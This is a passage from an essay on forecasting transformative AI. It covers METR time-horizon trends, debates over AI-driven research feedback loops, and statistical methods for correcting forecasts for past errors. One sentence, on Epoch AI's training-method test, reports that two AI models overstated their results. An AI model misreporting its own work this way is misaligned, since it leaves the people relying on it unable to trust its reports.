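That calculation bears on one of Wiblin's objections. METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people who have never seen the code, and in some cases an employee who knows it well might need only a tenth of the time. Measured against that employee, AI's time horizon would be a tenth as long, but that would delay any given milestone by only about a year.

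Measurement errors in the time horizon matter even less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

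Equal multiples of the time horizon are not always equally hard to achieve, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first increase would have overestimated how quickly AI would progress. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, equal multiples of task length added roughly equal difficulty, so extrapolating from the rapid growth since AI passed 30 minutes does not have the same flaw.

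A difference in growth rates matters much more than a difference in level. Naam estimates that at 80% success, time horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as those for Google's. If the time horizon for internal work doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half. If each doubling took twice as long, this would take three years, and benchmarks would be much further ahead by then. Naam says that between June and October, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend. This covers only four months at one company, but if the slower growth continues, forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks will become more overoptimistic each year.

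OpenAI's success rates suggest a smaller gap at about 50% success. Its agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, while METR's time horizon for the best public models is several working days, or around ten times as long. Early in 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the gap was two or three times. The two estimates use different methods, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that the gap has grown.

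### Patel, Erdil and AI research

Patel and Erdil predict very different dates for transformative AI but agree about much of this. Patel accepts that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything, and Erdil expects it to do impressive things next year. They mainly disagree about whether AI that is good at AI research would quickly acquire the abilities it lacks.

Patel used to be more doubtful, and in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term" (Patel, 2025). AI companies were building training exercises to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel, and he thought there would be little point in this if they were close to an AI that could learn as people do.

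By November 2026, Patel thought AI might not need to learn that way, though he still had not concluded that it could. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he observes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that three years later AI solved a Millennium problem without showing much ability to ask deep questions or create new fields of mathematics. That is a serious limitation for mathematicians, who want to understand their subject. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training method works, so a system that keeps combining and testing known ideas would be more valuable to them than to mathematicians. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

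A better training method usually improves AI at many things, so Patel thinks narrow skill at AI research would lead to general ability. He expects that skill to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. That answers part of the objection, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. AI therefore still seems poor at the step Wu described.

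Erdil doubts that AI could improve itself very far without more chips and data. In a "software-only singularity", AI finds more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of both, the improved AI finds still better ways, and the cycle continues until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil told Patel that the evidence isn't strong enough to consider this likely and put the chance at 10 to 20% over the next three years.

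Without that cycle, AI has to improve by slower means. Wiblin expects that by 2030 AI companies will be using so much of the world's chip and memory production that they can no longer expand by taking supplies from other industries. Progress might then slow, which would help explain a date such as 2040. Erdil has nevertheless moved towards shorter timelines. An earlier Patel interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu opens with a section titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

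A small change to the distance and speed model shows why the cycle matters so much. Let AI's speed double every k years instead of staying constant. If the distance is D and the starting speed is v, the time needed is

t = k × log₂(1 + D × ln 2 / (k × v))

If AI starts at a speed of one unit a year and that speed doubles every two years, it would cover 20 units in about six years and 30 units in about seven. The extra 10 units would add about one year, compared with ten years at a constant speed of one unit a year. Someone who shares Patel's view can therefore accept that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities and still expect superintelligence soon, while any extra distance matters to someone who shares Erdil's view.

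### Evidence about the feedback loop

AI companies use AI heavily in their research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and Patel cites this as evidence that the cycle has begun. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. But METR noted that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what to make of it.

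Wiblin gives some reasons to expect a weaker effect. Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands, but its progress has not sped up radically, perhaps because researchers compete for the same chips. An AI researcher also told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, thanks to shared code and other tools. This apparently enormous rise in productivity only helped keep AI progress steady, because the remaining problems kept getting harder.

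Epoch AI's test counts against Patel more directly than the café does. Inventing a training method is AI research with a measurable result, the kind of work he expects AI to do best. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Greenblatt's trial was slightly more encouraging. On an already well-optimised problem, the AI made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week, but it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

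Neither result rules out a rapid improvement like the one in mathematics. Greenblatt also thinks AI might greatly speed up research before it has excellent judgement, because much of current AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting work. Engineers with mediocre ideas who worked extremely fast would still be a big help. At the pace Greenblatt saw in early 2026, AI looked at least several years away from matching the judgement of the best human researchers.

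### Testing whether the error carries over

Testing whether benchmark errors carry over to real work requires the same forecasters to predict, in advance, AI's progress on work that nobody can check automatically. Fast progress on that work would not be enough evidence by itself, because the forecasters might have expected it. They could forecast the Remote Labor Index, US productivity growth, and the share of research projects that AI completes to the satisfaction of the scientists who proposed them. If the results fall as far towards the fast end of their forecast distributions as the benchmark results do, the forecasters generally underestimate the speed of progress. If benchmarks beat the forecasts again but the other results don't, it would be a mistake to move the forecasters' timelines earlier by the size of their benchmark errors.

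Wiblin would treat a simpler observation, AI-run shops making a profit in competition with human managers, as a major reason to expect full AGI soon. To test for forecasting errors as well, people would need to publish now when they expect this to happen. If the median forecast were 2032 and an AI-run shop made a profit in 2028, that would be much better evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress in general than another surprise in mathematics would be.

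The closest thing to such a result so far is the AI Futures Project's underestimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Research at an AI company is a real job, and these forecasters already expected very rapid progress. But the evidence that they underestimated the speedup depends on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which is very uncertain.

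## How large a correction the past errors justify

Past errors usually justify less than a full correction, because the average error comes from a limited number of surprises, many of them related. If AI has reached milestones in 60% of the forecast time on average, a full correction would cut a median forecast of 20 years to 12. Under reasonable assumptions, the same average justifies a median between 13 and 17 years, and a smaller correction if only part of the error carries over to forecasts of transformative AI.

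### How planners correct for past errors

Planners of large construction projects have the opposite problem, since their projects usually cost more and take longer than they expect. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman advised them to take an "outside view" by setting aside a project's details and looking at how similar projects turned out. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) illustrates this with Kahneman's experience on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to need 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years.

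Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed this idea into a method called reference class forecasting. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) presented its first practical use, forecasting the costs of large transport projects. The forecaster chooses a class of similar completed projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project within it. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a simpler version, in which the forecaster compares predicted with actual costs in a large sample and raises new estimates by the typical difference. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) cites average overruns of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Using these averages, a planner would raise a $100 million budget to $145 million for a railway, but only to $120 million for a road.

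For AI timelines, people propose the simpler version, which is a form of recalibration. The full version would need completed cases of transformative AI, and there are none.

Both versions depend on the choice of reference class. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised choosing more than one class and thinking again if their results differ. For AI, they differ. In the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, benchmark results tended to beat the forecasts, while computing power and the number of papers fell well short of them. Company leaders have mostly predicted their own products too early, as planners do with construction projects. Flyvbjerg blames part of the error in construction on strategic misrepresentation, in which people make a project look better than it is. Someone selling an AI product may have a similar motive, but a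 researcher filling in a survey has much less reason to exaggerate.

### Recalibration step by step

A forecaster who has chosen a set of past milestones can turn their errors into a correction as follows.

1. For each milestone AI has reached, divide the actual wait by the forecast wait and take the natural logarithm.
2. For each milestone AI has not reached, record how large the error must already be.
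3. Estimate the average error from both groups together.
4. Shrink the average towards zero, by more if there are few independent errors.
5. Apply the result to the new forecast.

Two forecasts from the 2016 survey of AI researchers illustrate the first step. The median forecast for writing simple Python code was ten years, and AI did it in five, so the ratio of actual to forecast time is 0.5 and its natural logarithm is −0.69. For publishable theorems, the forecast was 50 years and the wait was about ten, which gives a ratio of 0.2 and a logarithm of −1.61. On a logarithmic scale, half the forecast time and twice the forecast time count as equal and opposite errors, so they average to zero. The plain average of the ratios 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which would wrongly suggest a bias.

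Angry Birds is an example for the second step. The researchers expected AI to beat the best players in four years, and it had not done so after seven. The final ratio must be at least 1.75, so the logarithm must be at least 0.56. Statisticians have a standard way of using censored observations like this one. Let b be the average log error and s the spread of the errors around it. If errors follow a bell curve, a milestone whose log error must already exceed c contributes the probability

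1 − Φ((c − b) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve. A milestone AI has reached contributes the height of the bell curve at its actual error. The best estimate of b is the one that makes the whole record most probable.

Leaving out unreached milestones can make unbiased forecasts look as if they underestimated progress, because milestones that arrive sooner than forecast are more likely to have been reached already. In the earlier invented example of 200 unbiased forecasts, AI had reached 65 milestones after five and a half years. The geometric mean of the time those 65 took, as a fraction of the forecast time, was 0.62, almost the same as the 0.6 that seemed to call for a large correction. If the forecaster includes the other 135 as censored observations and knows how widely the errors spread, the estimate is 0.99, close to the correct value of 1.

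The fourth step is necessary because even unbiased forecasters will look too slow after a run of bad luck. The forecaster starts with a prior, which describes how large a bias they thought likely before seeing the record. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the errors have standard deviation σ, and there are n independent errors, the share of the average error to keep is

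w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

With many errors, w is close to 1 and the forecaster keeps nearly all of the average. With few errors, or widely scattered ones, most of it disappears. The corrected median wait is then

new median = old median × e^(w × average log error)

### A worked example

In this invented example, a forecaster has the results of ten milestones, which AI reached in 0.6 of the forecast time on average, so the average log error is ln 0.6, or −0.51. The log errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. The prior on the bias has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the typical milestone takes between 0.61 and 1.65 times as long as forecast.

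The forecaster's median date for transformative AI is 20 years away. Their waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve in the logarithm of the wait, with a log standard deviation of 1, so they give about a two-thirds chance that the wait will be between seven and 54 years. The lognormal shape is only a convenience, though *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* also fits lognormal curves to published forecasts of transformative AI.

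| What the ten errors are worth | Share of the average error kept | Corrected median | Chance within ten years | Corrected median if half the error carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no correction) | 0% | 20 years | 24% | 20 years |
| One independent error | 28% | 17.3 years | 29% | 18.6 years |
| Three independent errors | 54% | 15.2 years | 34% | 17.4 years |
| Ten independent errors | 80% | 13.3 years | 39% | 16.3 years |
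| Average applied in full | 100% | 12 years | 43% | 15.5 years |

The forecaster has ten errors in every row, and the rows differ only in how much separate information those errors contain. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, ten errors are worth

10 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of only 0.26 reduces ten to three. The real misses on language and mathematics probably have a stronger connection than that, because most of them came from the same improvements to the same models. Someone with ten such misses should therefore choose a row nearer to one than to ten. Errors about robots, chips and images would add more information per question.

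The prior matters about as much. If the ten errors count as three, halving the prior's standard deviation to 0.25 gives a corrected median of 17.8 years, while doubling it to 1 gives 13.1. Someone who thinks large biases are plausible will therefore make a larger correction from the same record. Setting the prior's mean to zero is also a judgement, but the history of technology forecasts supports it fairly well. The founders of AI expected AI too early, and tournament forecasters greatly overestimated carbon capture, so there was no strong reason in advance to expect errors about AI milestones to go in one direction.

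The last column allows for partial transfer, because errors in forecasting benchmarks may only partly carry over to forecasts of transformative AI. If a fraction r of the log error carries over, the forecaster multiplies the exponent by r. If the ten errors count as three and r is one half, the median moves from 20 years to 17.4, and the chance of arrival within ten years rises from 24% to 29%. That chance stays close to 29% if the forecaster instead gives a 50% chance that all of the error carries over and a 50% chance that none does.

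Multiplying the wait also assumes that forecasters make the same proportional error at every distance. The 2016 survey gives some reason to doubt this. Playing Angry Birds and folding laundry, which the researchers expected AI to master within about five years, took longer than forecast, whereas proving theorems, which they expected later, came much sooner than forecast. But most of the distant forecast dates haven't arrived yet, so any of those tasks that AI can already do must have come early, and the survey cannot yet show how the error changes with distance. A correction estimated from milestones two to ten years away is therefore less reliable for a date 20 years away than the formula suggests.

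### Shifting or widening

Multiplying every wait by the same number shifts a distribution without changing its shape. Forecasters who have erred in both directions may need to widen the distribution instead. Below, shifting means correcting to 15.2 years, and widening means raising the log standard deviation from 1 to 1.5.

| Correction to the invented timeline | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
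|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| Shift | 34% | 61% | 83% |
| Widen | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| Shift and widen | 39% | 57% | 74% |

Shifting a forecast earlier and widening it have nearly the same effect on the chance of arrival within ten years. Over 40 years, shifting raises the probability and widening lowers it. Someone deciding mainly whether to prepare for early arrival may not need to choose between them, but someone planning for the middle of the century does.

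To choose between shifting a forecast toward faster progress and widening it, the forecaster can check where past results fell in the distributions that people gave for them. If more than a quarter of the results fell in the fastest quarter, that calls for a shift. If more than half fell in the two outer quarters combined, that calls for widening. This method also works for forecasts of benchmark scores on a fixed date, where there may be no waiting time to compare. But it needs full distributions, and many published timelines give only a median.

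The benchmark questions in the Metaculus tournament show both faults. The fastest quarter of the forecast distributions held 47% of the results, and the slowest quarter held 22%. To recalibrate a new forecast directly from this record, a forecaster would give the fastest quarter of their distribution a 47% probability instead of 25%. In the invented timeline, that quarter ends after about ten years, so the chance of arrival by then would nearly double.

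This calculation leaves out shrinking and partial transfer, as does the last row of the worked example. Many of the questions also overlap, and the forecasts were for dates no more than about two years away. Using all 69 questions in the tournament, including those on computing power and papers, would remove the shift towards earlier dates. A forecaster could reasonably widen a timeline because of the benchmark record but give the shift much less weight.

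### Counting the same evidence twice

A correction only makes sense if the forecast doesn't already include it. Suppose the forecaster in the example started with a median of 26 years and lowered it to 20 after reading about the misses on MATH and MMLU. A colleague, unaware of this, applies the three-error correction to the 20 and gets 15.2. Although each person sensibly shrank the average error, the two corrections together multiply the original wait by 0.58, which is a bigger cut than applying the raw average of 0.6 in full.

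Correcting a survey or a Metaculus forecast can also overcorrect it, because some but not all of its contributors will have already corrected their own answers. Errors in forecasts made before 2023 show how people forecast then. By the end of 2025, Todd had fixed the two mistakes behind the slow forecasts from earlier that year, so the average error in those forecasts would be a poor guide to the error in Todd's later ones.

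Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 are a good test of how a forecaster does after taking past underestimates seriously. She had been writing about underestimates of AI since 2023, and registered her answers to the AI Digest survey in December 2024. She reported in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey and greatly underestimated revenue. The one benchmark she didn't overestimate was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a huge jump about a week after she answered. She thought she had made the opposite errors in earlier years, though she had not registered clear forecasts then. Raising her benchmark forecasts to correct for the underestimates of 2022 would have made most of them worse.

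Whether the same news counts as an underestimate also depends on the forecaster's starting point. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) looks back at the first eight months of 2025, when time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. Anyone who had extended the historical trend had underestimated progress. But Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was plausible, including a time horizon of eight hours by that August. That did not happen, which gave Greenblatt a reason to put less weight on the fastest possibilities.

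The safest errors to use are therefore those from forecasts made with the forecaster's current method. These are usually few, because recent forecasts have had little time to resolve, so the formula will shrink the correction heavily. Older errors enlarge the sample, but many come from mistakes the forecaster no longer makes. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for most benchmarks in the AI Digest survey were close to the results, so a recalibration based on that survey alone would change benchmark forecasts very little.

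### Cotra's update of 2022

Cotra's "biological anchors" report, published in 2020, was one of the most influential timelines. It estimated how much computation training transformative AI would take, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and then estimated when developers would be able to afford it. The median date was in the early 2050s. Two years later, she moved it to 2040. She also raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved the date by which she gave a 10% chance from about 2032 to about 2026.

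Measured from 2022, Cotra's expected wait fell from about 30 years to 18, or to 0.6 times its earlier length. This change is as large as applying the full average error in the worked example, but she made it mostly for reasons other than past errors. She listed seven reasons for shortening her timeline, roughly in order of importance, and surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks was sixth. She wrote that she was unsure how much it should count and that it might deserve more weight.

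Her main reason was that she had changed her mind about what transformative AI would require. She had previously imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly help build better ones. She also thought such systems might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Another forecaster whose timeline already included these ideas can't use either change to decide how far to move it.

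Cotra was also surprised in the other direction. She had expected companies to find more valuable uses for language models by then, and their failure to do so made her somewhat less impressed by the models. Attributing her update only to the MATH and MMLU results leaves out both this surprise and the larger reasons for the update.

She calculated what the change in her probability for 2036 implied. The odds went from 15 to 85 to 35 to 65, which is an increase by a factor of

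(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.05

So what she had learned from events and further thought had to be about three times as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2036 as if it wouldn't. In the worked example, the correction from 24% to 34% multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. Other forecasters can check a revision they made by feel by calculating how strong the evidence for it would have to be. If they can't point to evidence that strong, they have probably revised too far.

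Revising individual probabilities by hand can also distort a distribution. A reader noticed that Cotra's new figures gave a 10% chance before 2026, only 5% between 2026 and 2030, and then 20% between 2030 and 2036. The chance dipped in the late 2020s for no obvious reason. Cotra had warned that her numbers were volatile. Multiplying every waiting time by the same factor would have avoided the dip, but it would have left out most of her reasons for the revision.

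She thought social pressure could be distorting her judgement in either direction. A large revision might make people think less of her original report, which gave her a reason to revise too little. But most people around her already had short timelines, and she heard much more criticism for being too slow than for being too fast.

### Correcting the inputs

Cotra's biological anchors report gave explicit figures for its assumptions, so people could later correct those instead of the final date. Scott Alexander describes the results in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The report's model, and a 2023 version by Tom Davidson that allowed AI to speed up its own development, came close on how fast companies would increase their spending on AI and how quickly computation would get cheaper. But both models badly underestimated improvements in algorithms, which reduce the computation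 needed for a given result. They put this improvement at about 30% a year, when it was closer to 200%.

Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The models used a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, but the actual rate was 10.7-fold. Suppose that transformative AI requires a trillion times as much effective compute as the best system of 2020. Reaching that level would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 at 10.7-fold growth. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's full model in 2025, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

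Unlike recalibration from milestones, this approach does not require guessing how much of an error about mathematics tests carries over to transformative AI, because the faulty assumption is already part of the timeline. But correcting the growth rate does not check the other half of the model, the amount of computation that transformative AI requires. Alexander notes that 2030 matches the current mood among forecasters, but this is weak support because the same recent progress influenced both the mood and the new inputs.

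Correcting the inputs and then applying a general correction for missed milestones would also be a mistake, because the two corrections overlap. Faster improvement in algorithms is one of the reasons AI reached many milestones early. In the simple calculation, multiplying the corrected 12 years by the 0.76 from the three-error row would reduce the wait to nine years, but it would count much of the same evidence twice.

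Correcting a model's inputs in hindsight makes the model look easier to fix than it was. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of an old image-recognition system, and she chose a slower rate than the study found because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be harder. Under her model, a timeline as short as today's median had less than a 10% chance. Astral Codex Ten credits Marius Hobbhahn with seeing in 2022 that the model was probably overconfident because it used fixed numbers for uncertain growth rates. If Cotra had used a range for each rate, the model would have produced a wider range of timelines and a higher probability of early arrival, even without a better estimate of algorithmic progress.

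Forecasters who extrapolate a trend can make a similar correction by changing which years they use. In March 2026, Cotra reconsidered her January forecast that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. From a starting point of five hours, the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave about 16 hours, the trend since 2024 gave 43, and the trend in 2025 alone gave 54. She concluded that she would probably have done better using only the previous year. A forecast based on a single year responds faster when progress speeds up, but it depends on a handful of models. METR's November results suggest a time horizon of about 35 hours, roughly midway between the lowest and highest of these extrapolations.

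### Rescaling *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has come close to recalibrating a timeline by formula. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027* and stretched the rest of the scenario to match. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, 21 months before January 2027, and at 65% speed those 21 months become 32. This takeoff then runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

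They did not shrink the 65% towards 100%, even though it came from only 15 predictions, many of them related. Instead they treated the stretched scenario as one method among several, which has a similar effect. In August this method gave a date of mid-2027 for an automated coder, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows that Kokotajlo gave that date little weight. The group's model gave December 2027, and he moved his forecast only one month earlier, about a sixth of the way to the stretched scenario's date.

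Lifland corrected in the opposite direction, toward later dates. In 2025, the group's earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and Lifland chose 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. By August 2026, 2030 looked like the better forecast and the earlier model's too early, so Lifland again chose a later date than the new model's. The margin was smaller because the new model had been tested more.

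Within three months, METR's estimate that AI had greatly accelerated research at Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to move all of their forecasts earlier. Their model simulates many possible futures, and they kept only those in which AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution would then have been growing more slowly than in most of the futures they had kept.

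Selecting simulations this way conditions the forecast on new evidence but doesn't correct for a habit of forecasting too slowly. It works well if the model was right about which unlikely futures were possible. But a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of the model, so the result depends on that version's most extreme simulations. A surprise that big is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what they had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Until they do, they can't tell whether the next surprise is likely to be in the same direction.

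### The date that people correct

For surveys, the choice of which median to correct can matter far more than the size of the correction. Adamczewski puts the 2023 survey's medians at 2047 for HLMI and 2110 for full automation. The three-error correction in the worked example multiplies the wait by 0.76, so applying it from 2023 would move 2047 to 2041 and 2110 to 2089.

Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions and to take the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has little confidence that using the median is an improvement, but it is a defensible choice. Applying the same correction to 2073 gives 2061, still 14 years later than the uncorrected date of 2047.
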